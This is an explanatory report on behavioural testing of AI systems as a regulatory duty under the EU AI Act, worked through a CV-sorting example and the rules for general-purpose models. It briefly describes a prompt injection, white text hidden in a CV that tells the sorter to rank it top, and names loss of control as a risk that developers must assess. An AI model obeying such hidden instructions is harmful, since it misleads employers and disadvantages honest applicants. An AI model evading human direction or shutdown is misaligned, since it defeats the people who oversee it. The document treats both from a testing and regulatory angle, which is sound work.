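# Behavioural Evaluation of AI Systems Across the Lifecycle as a Regulatory Duty

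## What a duty to test an AI system's behaviour consists of

Behavioural evaluation means testing an AI system by giving it inputs and judging its outputs or actions, without examining its internal workings. Developers do it to find out whether a new version is better than the old one, and increasingly because a law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, the laws of California and New York on the most capable AI models, US medical device rules, the rules for automated vehicles, China's standard for generative AI and New York City's law on hiring software all contain some form of the duty. Most of them apply it across the system's lifecycle, from design and training through release, updates and use to withdrawal, and most require a written record that an authority can inspect.

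Lawmakers rely on behaviour because, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. It can therefore be difficult to tell whether somebody who applied for a job or a public benefit has been unfairly disadvantaged. An engineer can work out from drawings how much weight a bridge will bear, but nobody can yet reliably work out how a large AI model will rank two job applicants from the billions of numbers inside it. The practical way to find out is to give the model applicants and check how it ranks them.

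### Three ways to check a CV sorter

Suppose a supermarket chain receives forty thousand job applications a year and buys a program to rank the CVs. Someone wants to know whether the program treats women and men alike.

In a behavioural evaluation of a program that ranks CVs, for example, the tester takes two thousand CVs, copies each one with only the first name changed, runs both sets through the program and compares the rankings. She doesn't need to know how the program works, but she does need permission to submit CVs and read the scores. She learns only how the program treats the CVs she tried. If it marks down applicants who list a women's football club, and none of her CVs mentions one, she will miss this.

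To inspect the internals of the model, the trained component that does the ranking, an engineer examines the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a CV. The engineer looks for a pattern that tracks the applicant's sex, then alters that pattern to see whether the ranking changes. This could catch the football problem even if nobody had thought of football. But it requires full access to the model, which developers rarely give outsiders, and the methods remain unreliable on large models.

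An audit of procedures examines the company rather than the program's behaviour. The auditor reads documents and interviews staff to find out who chose the training data, who approved the release, and what happens when a rejected applicant complains, but may never run the program. Good procedures don't guarantee an unbiased program, and a careless firm may produce one by luck.

People use the word "audit" for several kinds of evaluation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed beforehand. This definition covers both testing a system by swapping the names in its inputs and reviewing its documents. The paper also distinguishes auditability from explainability. It considers a system auditable if outsiders can check it against a standard, using documents, logs and access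 to data, even if nobody can explain its individual decisions. Legislators can therefore require a system to be auditable without requiring it to be explainable.

Verma and colleagues cite the case of COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of several thousand people arrested in one Florida county and, without seeing the formula, compared them with what those people went on to do. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been given a higher-risk label. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both statements could be true, and when two groups reoffend at different overall rates, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both standards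 at once. ProPublica's purely behavioural test revealed a real disparity, but it could not settle whether the program had failed, because that requires someone to choose the measure first.

### Benchmarks, red teams, field trials and monitoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs, such as the two thousand pairs of CVs or a thousand exam questions with an answer key. Anyone who has the set can repeat the test and compare versions. How much the score proves depends partly on the size of the set. If a program fails with probability *p* on each case, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After a thousand cases without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. For the supermarket, that still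 allows up to about 120 failures a year. The calculation also assumes that the test CVs are a fair sample of the real ones and that the developer has not trained the program on the test CVs, which can happen by accident once a benchmark is public.

In red-teaming, people or other AI models deliberately try to make the system misbehave, rather than testing it on a fair sample of cases. For instance, they might hide a line of white text in a CV that instructs the program to rank it top. Finding a failure proves that it is possible, but finding none proves much less, because the result depends on who tried, for how long and with what tools. Red-teaming also gives no failure rate, since nobody knows how often real applicants would try the same tricks.

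In a field trial, the system does real work on a small scale while somebody watches. One branch might use the sorter for three months while a recruiter ranks the same applications without seeing its scores. Trials reveal things that laboratory testers didn't think of, such as CVs photographed on a phone, but they also expose real applicants to a system that is still being tested.

Monitoring in use continues after general release, through logs, complaints, spot checks and outcomes. The data are as realistic as possible, but they are incomplete because the chain learns only how the people it hired turned out, not how those the program rejected would have done.

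Testing has to continue after launch, because both the system and the CVs it receives can change. A programmer who changes ten lines of ordinary software can often argue that the rest will behave as before, but retraining can shift numbers throughout a model. An update meant to improve its reading of French CVs may therefore change how it treats a gap in employment. The system can also change without retraining if the software company rewrites the model's instructions or its supplier switches to a newer model. Applicants change too, and a sorter that did well on CVs from 2022 now has to handle ones written with a chatbot.

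### Model and system, provider and deployer

The model turns an input into an output. The system is the model plus everything people need in order to use it. In a CV sorter, that includes the code that extracts text from a PDF, the instructions, the screen on which a recruiter sees the ranking, and the rule that only the top twenty applicants get an interview. The same language model may also be used in a homework tutor and a customer service line, but tests on the sorter reveal little about the tutor. Tests on the model alone will not reveal that the sorter's PDF reader scrambles two-column layouts and lowers the ranking of everyone who uses one.

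The provider is the company that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer, here the supermarket chain, is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Neither can do all the testing. The provider can rerun a benchmark on every version but may never see a real applicant. The chain knows who applies and decides where the cut-off falls, but probably employs nobody who could design a red-team exercise. If the provider has built its sorter on another company's model, that company has information that both the provider and the chain need.

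### The parts of a duty

Drafters of a testing law have to decide what providers must test, because a duty only to "test the system" would oblige them to do very little. The law can name a property, such as accuracy, a difference in scores between the sexes, or usefulness to someone building a weapon. Alternatively, it can let each provider choose what to test after assessing the risks itself.

A duty to test may also set a threshold that the system must meet. A numerical threshold is easy to enforce but may be set at the wrong level. A term like "appropriate" can be adapted to each case, but it lets the provider decide what counts as passing. Some drafters set no threshold and require only that the provider publish its result.

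A duty to retest can apply at fixed intervals, continuously, or after a specific event. That event is usually a substantial modification, which is a change after release that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A provider that ships small updates every two weeks may never trigger a retest, even though a year of those updates can add up to a different product.

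Who tests a system affects how much people trust the results. Verma and colleagues describe internal auditors as useful for improving a product while it is still being developed. Outsiders do not find these auditors credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. External auditors are independent, but if they start only after release, harm can spread before anyone fixes the cause.

The provider must also keep technical documentation to show an authority how it built, tested and controlled the system. A pass rate on its own is nearly useless, because a reader needs the version, inputs, settings and failures to check it. According to Verma and colleagues, AI developers tend to regard such record-keeping as time-consuming and optional, and often work on several projects at once. The drafters must also decide whether to open the documentation to an authority on request, an outside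 assessor, the deployer or the public, since a rejected applicant is usually the last to get access.

A failed test may lead to a repair, a fine, withdrawal from the market, or no consequence at all. In the last case, the provider must test the system but does not have to act on the result.

### How European product law works

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, because of their use or their role in a regulated product. For these systems, the EU borrowed a scheme it already applied to toys, machinery and pressure equipment. That scheme took its present shape in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework.

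Legislators write only the essential requirements. According to the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), these set the results a manufacturer must achieve, or the hazards it must deal with, and leave the technical solution open. For example, a rule might say that a toy must not choke a small child and let engineers work out the permitted size of its parts. Legislators then do not need to rewrite the law each time technology changes, because compliance is judged against the state of technical knowledge when the product goes on the market.

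Harmonised standards supply the detail, and the Commission requests them from one of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI. Once the Official Journal publishes the reference to a standard, a manufacturer who follows it gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Using a standard is voluntary, as the European Commission notes in its guidance on standards, and a manufacturer may prove compliance another way. A manufacturer who follows a standard must still assess the product's risks and check that the standard covers them all.

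Developing a standard takes six years on average, and a Commission proposal of October 2026 would cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Parliament and Council must still examine the proposal. Even four years is a long time in AI, where a leading model can become obsolete within a year.

Next comes conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that the product meets its requirements. It ranges from internal control by the manufacturer, for simple products, to full quality assurance with an outside examination of the design. Manufacturers may assess many products themselves, but for riskier ones they must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. According to the European Commission, this body usually checks the manufacturer's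 quality management, the design and the product's compliance. On another route, it examines one product type and then checks whether the finished goods conform to it. This works well for products such as kettles, which do not change after they leave the factory.

The manufacturer then signs a declaration taking sole responsibility and affixes the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product met the rules when it went on the market. No central EU body grants it, according to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance. "Manufacturer" includes a firm that has a product made and sells it under its own name, much like the provider of an AI system. The manufacturer must keep the declaration and technical documentation up to date, retain them for at least ten years, and give them to a national authority on request.

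Software updates fit awkwardly into this scheme. The European Commission's Blue Guide treats an update as a substantial modification if it changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, if it also changes the nature of the hazard or raises the risk, and if someone then makes the product available. A substantially modified product counts as new and needs a fresh assessment, but nobody has to repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect. This exemption makes sense for a kettle with a new handle, but with a retrained model, the only way to show that some behaviour is unaffected may be to run the test again.

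After the sale, national market surveillance authorities check products, demand documents and can order a repair, withdrawal or recall. The European Commission says the whole scheme ultimately depends on their work. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission itself calls market surveillance "insufficient". In 2024 authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants, up from 82 the year before. In 2025 they selected imported toys and small electronics from four big online marketplaces because they expected problems, and laboratory tests found 84 per cent of these products dangerous. That figure can't be generalised to all products, but it shows that many dangerous ones can get past a system in which manufacturers vouch for their own products.

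Accounts also differ on how far the scheme covers a product's later life. In the Blue Guide, the European Commission says the 2008 reform gave enforcement over a product's whole life as much weight as the rules for its launch. But according to Ashton's summary, the Commission's own evaluation later in 2022 found that the framework still centres on the moment of first sale. The evaluators were concerned with repair and recycling, but the same problem is harder for an AI system that its provider updates every month.

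A provider that has completed these steps holds a file of test results and a signed declaration. One question, in Europe and elsewhere, is whether the file shows that the provider understands its system, or only that the system gave acceptable answers when tested. The sorter's provider could have ten thousand good results and no idea why the program ranks one applicant above another. The other question is whether passing a conformity assessment, or its equivalent elsewhere, shows that people can oversee the system by understanding, questioning, overriding or stopping it while it is in use. A recruiter who must approve four hundred rankings in a morning may have an override button and everything else an assessor would look for on paper, but too little time to judge each ranking.

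## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk, including recruitment, biometrics, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. A supermarket's CV sorter therefore falls under the strictest product rules. A system can also qualify through Annex I, a list of older EU product laws, if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or medical device and that product needs third-party assessment. A provider who believes that an Annex III system poses no significant risk may document the reasons, register the system and skip the other high-risk requirements. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, including those that rank job applicants.

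None of the strict rules binds providers yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, merges the old and new wording article by article.

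The postponement covers the articles that classify systems as high-risk and place duties on providers, but not the articles on conformity assessment, post-market monitoring and incident reports. The latter have formally applied since August 2026, though it is hard to see whom they could bind while no system yet counts as high-risk.

Suppose, then, that the sorter's provider plans to release it in January 2028, a month after the rules start to apply.

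### Thresholds the provider sets for itself

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system and repeat the process throughout the lifecycle. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns after release, and take measures against them. For the sorter, the risks might include ranking women lower, penalising career gaps, and recruiters who stop reading after the twentieth name. The provider must also consider people under 18, which matters for a supermarket that hires sixteen-year-olds.

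Article 9 requires any remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not say who decides, so the provider does, at least until an authority asks about it. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It therefore largely excludes the risk created when a chain gives its recruiters no time to think about the system's output.

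The provider must test the sorter before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it fixed beforehand. Suppose it uses the two thousand name-swapped pairs of CVs and decides that a swap may move an applicant by more than ten places in at most 1 per cent of pairs. If thirteen pairs fail, the observed rate is 0.65 per cent. Because the pairs are only a sample, the provider can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1.03 per cent. The sorter therefore passes if the threshold applies to the observed rate, but fails if it applies to the upper bound. With nine failures, the upper bound is roughly 0.8 per cent and the sorter passes on both measures.

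Article 9 doesn't specify whether the provider should use the raw rate or the upper bound, what confidence level it needs, or why ten places and 1 per cent were the right numbers. It requires only that the numbers be "appropriate to the intended purpose". Setting the threshold before testing prevents the provider from choosing one to fit the results. But the provider doesn't have to lodge the threshold with anyone, so the main evidence that it was set first is the provider's own dated paperwork.

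Article 10 also requires the CVs used for testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative, as far as possible free of errors, and suited to the place and setting where the system will be used. CVs from German engineers, for example, are unsuitable for testing a system that ranks applicants for shelf-stacking jobs in Portugal.

Some tests need information that data protection law normally prohibits using. To find out whether the sorter marks down applicants of a particular ethnic origin, the provider may need to know the ethnic origin of real applicants. The permission to use such data is now in a new Article 4a, and in 2026 the European Union extended it from providers to deployers, so the chain can run the same check itself. Either may use the data only where strictly necessary and where synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice, and must delete them after correcting the bias. The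 chain has no duty to run this check, so I don't expect many deployers to do so unprompted.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. For some systems, accuracy can be measured in more than one way. A CV sorter could be judged by how often it agrees with an experienced recruiter or by whether the people it ranks high still work for the employer a year later, and it might do well on one measure and badly on the other. The provider chooses the metric and must declare it, along with the level of accuracy, in the instructions for use. Employers can then compare suppliers, provided the suppliers have chosen the same metric.

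Article 15 also covers manipulated inputs, such as a CV with instructions hidden in white text, and feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. If the sorter learned from the chain's hires, and the chain interviewed only the top twenty people in each ranking, the sorter would be learning from its own past rankings.

### Ten years of reports, six months of logs

The provider must write the technical documentation before release and keep it current. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's purpose and version, its general logic and main design choices, the training data, the risk management system, and why the chosen metrics suit the AI system. Point 2(g) matters most for testing. It covers the test procedures, the test data, the metrics (including those for potentially discriminatory impacts), the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people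 responsible.

Because the file must include all test reports, a provider that ran the name test six times and passed on the sixth should have six reports in it. The signature identifies someone an authority can question, but it doesn't mean that anyone outside the company watched the test. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to design. The 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps.

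Article 12 also requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. The provider of a CV sorter has to work out which events are relevant, and could log every score with the model version that produced it or record much less.

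Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after release. Article 19 requires it to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, but the minimum is only six months unless another law sets a different one. Deployers have the same minimum for logs. If an applicant learns after eight months that the sorter ranked her near the bottom, the provider might still have a signed report on two thousand pairs of test CVs but no record of her case.

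Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of written policies on design, data, changes, incident reporting and who is responsible for what. It must state which tests the provider will run before, during and after development, and how often, though Article 17 sets no minimum frequency. The provider may scale the system to its size, but a small firm must still provide the same level of protection.

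### Internal control and the notified body

The provider must check a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before release. Article 43 prescribes internal control for every area of Annex III except biometrics, the only area where a notified body has a role.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | All Annex III providers outside biometrics; biometric providers who have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, if they wish | All other biometric providers |
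| Quality management | The provider checks its own system | The body assesses it, then audits it periodically |
| Documentation | The provider examines its own file | The body examines the file |
| Tests | The provider relies on its own | The body may demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's don't satisfy it |
| Training and test data | No outsider need see them | The body gets full access where relevant and necessary, if appropriate by remote connection |
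| The model itself | No outsider need see it | The body gets access only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient |
| Outcome | The provider's declaration | A certificate for up to four years, and the provider's declaration |

A notified body may request access to the trained model and its parameters only after finding that the documents, data and tests are not enough to determine whether the system complies. This is reasonable if tests usually reveal faults. But if no test triggers a fault, the body may never have grounds to request access.

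If there is no harmonised standard to follow, a biometric provider must go to a notified body for an outside assessment. The sorter's provider still uses internal control, so it has to interpret the requirements itself and then assess its system against its own interpretation. The Commission may move other Annex III areas to the notified-body route by delegated act, after weighing how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies exist.

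AI systems in Annex I products follow the assessment procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it. The body that assesses a medical device therefore has the same powers over tests, data and model access. The 2026 amendments also made the quality management system part of that assessment.

The European Union changed several other parts of the machinery of assessment in the same law:

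- Bodies already notified under an Annex I product law may assess AI systems in their field, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A single application can cover both regimes.
- A new annex sorts AI systems into codes, so that a body competent in tabular data doesn't automatically get to assess generative AI.
- The Commission's AI Office becomes responsible for some assessments before release. They concern systems that need a third-party check and that either run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, or form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Since the same-company rule excludes Annex I products, it will mostly catch biometric systems. The Commission must hand the actual work to notified bodies, and the provider pays.
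- Machinery leaves the scheme almost entirely. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- For the remaining Annex I products, the Commission may switch off particular AI Act duties where the product law already gives equal protection.

Whether these changes weaken the testing of factory robots or medical devices depends on delegated acts that the Commission has not yet adopted. The law forbids a lower level of protection, but what counts as "equivalent" is open to dispute.

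The sorter's provider signs its declaration, affixes the CE mark, enters the system in an EU database and releases it.

### After release

Article 72 obliges the provider to collect and analyse data on the sorter's performance while it is in use, and to check whether it still meets the requirements. The chain holds much of this data, and must monitor the sorter according to the instructions and tell the provider what it finds. If the chain has reason to think that the sorter presents a risk, it must stop using the sorter and inform the provider and the authority.

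The provider must set out its methods in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan. The amended version calls only for guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The European Union says this gives providers the flexibility to fit the plan to their own organisation. However, an authority supervising twenty CV sorters may receive twenty plans that measure different things. Even if the guidance is published on time, it will arrive only three months before a CV sorter's provider needs it.

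Serious incidents have deadlines under Article 73. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits:

- 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, in the ordinary case
- 10 days if somebody has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement, or for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

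The provider may submit an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes until it has informed the authorities. A provider that releases updates every two weeks should therefore keep an unchanged copy of the system.

These deadlines suit events such as a crash or a power cut. A CV sorter's most likely serious incident is a breach of equality law, which the definition covers but which tends to emerge as a pattern. In March the chain notices that fewer women are reaching interviews for warehouse jobs. In April it checks whether fewer women applied. In June an analyst traces the drop to the ranking. The fifteen days run from awareness, and a lawyer could argue that awareness began in any of those three months.

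### Retraining the sorter

By early 2029, far more applicants are writing their CVs with chatbots. The provider declared that the sorter agrees with experienced recruiters on at least 80 per cent of a test set, but on recent CVs agreement has fallen to 74 per cent. The provider retrains the model on thirty thousand newer applications. Must the sorter go through conformity assessment again?

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unforeseen change that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Whether retraining counts therefore depends heavily on what the provider wrote in 2028. Point 2(f) of Annex IV provides for a detailed description of changes determined in advance. Suppose the provider wrote in the file that it would retrain the sorter once a year on the previous twelve months' applications, keep the architecture and purpose, repeat every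 test, and release the result only if agreement was at least 80 per cent and the upper bound on the name test stayed below 1 per cent. The retrained sorter reaches 83 per cent agreement, and ten of two thousand pairs fail the name test, which puts the upper bound at about 0.85 per cent. The change was foreseen, so the provider adds the signed reports to the file and releases the new version without a new assessment.

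The case would be harder if the file contained no such entry. The provider would argue that the retraining hasn't affected compliance because the system still passes every test. An authority could point to recital 128, in the Act's preamble, which calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, as retraining nearly always could. The provider has the stronger argument on the wording, since the articles take precedence over the recitals, but its argument is weaker on the purpose of the rule because its tests are evidence only of the behaviour they cover.

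If the provider had also retrained the sorter to predict which applicants would quit within a year, its intended purpose would have changed, and wording about annual retraining, however carefully drafted, would not cover that change.

Providers therefore have a reason to write broad entries. "We will retrain the model periodically to improve performance" would cover almost any change. The requirement for a "detailed description" ought to rule out such entries, but on the internal-control route nobody outside the company has to read them before release. In the US, by contrast, regulators can approve a plan of this kind for a medical device in advance. The EU routes also differ in who classifies a change. A provider with a certificate must tell its notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment. The sorter's provider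 makes that decision itself and, if it judges the change substantial, also carries out the new assessment.

If the chain's own IT staff make a substantial modification to the sorter, Article 25 makes the chain the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then give the chain documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing.

The definition does not cover a system that nobody has altered. The sorter slipped from 80 to 74 per cent without any change by the provider, because the applicants had changed. That drop calls for monitoring under Article 72 and corrective action under Article 20, but it is not a modification, however different the sorter's results have become.

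### A hospital and two airports

Philosophers have long argued about when an object remains the same after its parts are replaced, and the definition of substantial modification makes this a practical question. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a hospital program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients than the training data contained. The provider repeatedly retrains the program overnight for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and a module that explains each result by describing what would have changed it. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee.

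Accuracy holds steady, and the provider insists the system is the same. But clinicians find the explanations are now useless for talking to families, and many want a full reassessment. Twelve institutions hold licences for the program.

For Ferrario, a system persists only if three things stay the same: its technical function, its "trustworthiness profile" (the commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation that define proper working) and the level at which it meets those commitments. By that test the hospital has a new system, unless the provider planned the changes in advance and the overall level did not fall. The Act probably leads to the same conclusion more directly, because the fairness constraints and the explanation module were unplanned, and useless explanations bear on the duty to let deployers interpret the output. Someone monitoring only accuracy would have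 missed these changes. It is less clear who is responsible for the new assessment, because both the provider and the hospital changed the program.

His other case compares two systems at one moment. A vendor offers face recognition systems A and B to two airports. They share the same underlying open-source models and passed the same tests, but A is faster and costs much more. The buyers say A and B are the same product, because speed makes no difference to passengers who are queuing anyway. The vendor disagrees. Ferrario points out that the Act contains no test for deciding whether two systems are the same, and this affects much more than prices. It is also unclear whether the vendor must fix A as well if B misidentifies someone, or whether the original test reports still count if a reseller puts its own name and screen on the CV sorter.

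He would compare purpose, profile and level here too, counting speed only if the vendor had included it in the profile. This makes the argument easier to follow, but whoever writes the profile still strongly influences the answer. His method for measuring the level has a bigger weakness. He would combine accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into one score with a few broad steps, and consider reassessment when a system drops a step, so a temporary dip in one measure needn't matter if the others stay high. But under the Act, doing well on one requirement doesn't make up for failing another, so a sorter that becomes more accurate but less fair to women could keep its score and still break the law.

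Ferrario offers a way of thinking rather than a tested procedure. He argues persuasively that it is "practically untenable" to anticipate every permissible change, above all for generative AI, and he expects some companies to exploit the vagueness to avoid reassessment. For example, the provider of a sorter built on another company's language model can plan its own retraining, but it can hardly describe in detail a replacement model that its supplier hasn't built yet.

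### One standard so far

The European Commission requested harmonised standards for high-risk systems from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, came in October 2026. The Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had published the standard's reference, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other standards were still in development then.

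A quality management standard can help the provider of a CV sorter organise its testing, assign responsibility and control changes. It doesn't specify what counts as accurate for a CV sorter, how large a gap between women and men is too large, how many test cases are needed or which events to log. Its legal effect is also a little uncertain. Article 40 gives the presumption of conformity for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and quality management is in Article 17, although the 2026 amendments refer to a presumption for both.

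More standards may not fill all the gaps. Vera Lúcia Raposo notes in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the same standards have to serve healthcare, policing and education, and that a standard that works in one field can be close to meaningless in another. A standard on accuracy could require every provider to justify its metric and report a confidence interval, which would settle the argument over the thirteen failed pairs, but it could hardly set the 1 per cent figure.

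In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the drafting of EU standards for AI more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because the people who draft these standards may end up deciding how much unfairness the law tolerates.

If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission may write common specifications of its own, which carry the same presumption.

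### Whether the delay helped

In the recitals to the amending law, the European Union attributes the postponement to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, and concludes that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. This is plausible for the sorter's provider, which would have had to prove an "appropriate" level of accuracy without a standard to cite, and in some countries to an authority that did not yet exist.

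Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, accepts only part of this. Standards are voluntary, so the law could apply without them, but it did need enforcement structures in the member states. She considers their absence the more substantial cause of the delay. That seems right for systems on internal control, where the possibility that an authority will ask for the file is the only outside check before something goes wrong. It also makes the delay look more like cover for governments that were late in setting up these structures than help for companies that lacked guidance.

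Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the amendments left its design alone. Standards were still unfinished, notified bodies were still scarce, and a provider unsure of its duties in 2026 could be just as unsure in 2027. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by several European organisations, calls for the safeguards to be in force, but it also objects that the Commission reopened the law instead of supporting it with guidance, resources, standards and strong enforcement. Since critics who want less regulation and critics who want more agree that the delay alone solved nothing, they are probably right.

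They may still be wrong about the outcome. The first harmonised standard appeared a few weeks after Raposo's article, and bodies that already assess medical devices can now move into AI work more easily. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply in December 2027 whether or not the remaining standards exist. If the standards don't exist by then, providers will be in roughly the same position as in the summer of 2026.

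The delay gave providers sixteen more months to qualify for an exemption from these rules. Under Article 111, the rules don't cover a high-risk system that was on the market before they start to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The amending law requires only a single unit to have been on the market by then. A provider who sells one copy of its CV-sorting system in November 2027 can keep selling that version for years without a risk management system, signed test reports or a declaration of conformity. Only systems meant for public authorities face a final deadline, in August 2030. The delay also gave providers a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged, since retraining it might count as a significant change and trigger every duty at once.

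## General-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act

A firm that sells a CV sorter may have built it on a larger company's language model, which may also be used to write software and answer medical questions for millions of people. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to systems with particular uses, so they don't cover the larger company. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, meaning those able to do many tasks. Every provider of such a model must document it. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them and reduce their risks.

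These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Which models count

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once the model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe.

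By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the Act's threshold of 10^25. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but unlike a test score, a provider can calculate it before training starts.

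A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can change the criteria as technology develops and must publish a list of the models covered, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. Few companies are involved.

A provider can't avoid the rules by offering a model only inside its own products. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when the provider builds it into a system and sells that system or puts it into service. Some purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

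### The duties in Article 55

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Article 55, which requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use
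- track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The article doesn't specify a test, a score or an interval for retesting. The detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose Safety and Security chapter is forty pages long. The Commission appointed independent experts with backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

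### A framework before the release

Suppose the company behind the sorter's language model has signed the Code and plans to release a successor in June 2027. The company needs a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks across all its models. Management must approve the framework at least two weeks before the release, and no later than four weeks after the company notifies the Commission of the model. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

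The company must examine four risks regardless of the model. Three involve people using the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, for large-scale cyberattacks, or to manipulate large populations or important decision-makers. The fourth is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The company must also look for other risks, using a list of examples that includes discrimination and harm to public mental health. It must write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.

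For each of the four systemic risks, the framework must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the company decides on safeguards before it needs them. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

One tier for cyberattacks might begin when a model can complete half of forty professional hacking exercises. The company chooses the exercises and the threshold, much as the sorter's provider chose its own 1 per cent figure. But it has to justify the threshold in writing to the regulator, which will have the framework at least about a week before the release. It also has to leave a safety margin for tests that underestimate the model's abilities, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that fail.

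If a provider finds a risk unacceptable by its own criteria, it must not develop the model further, use it internally or release it until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. The Code doesn't set a maximum level of risk for all providers, so two providers could reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models while both following their own frameworks.

### How hard the tests must try

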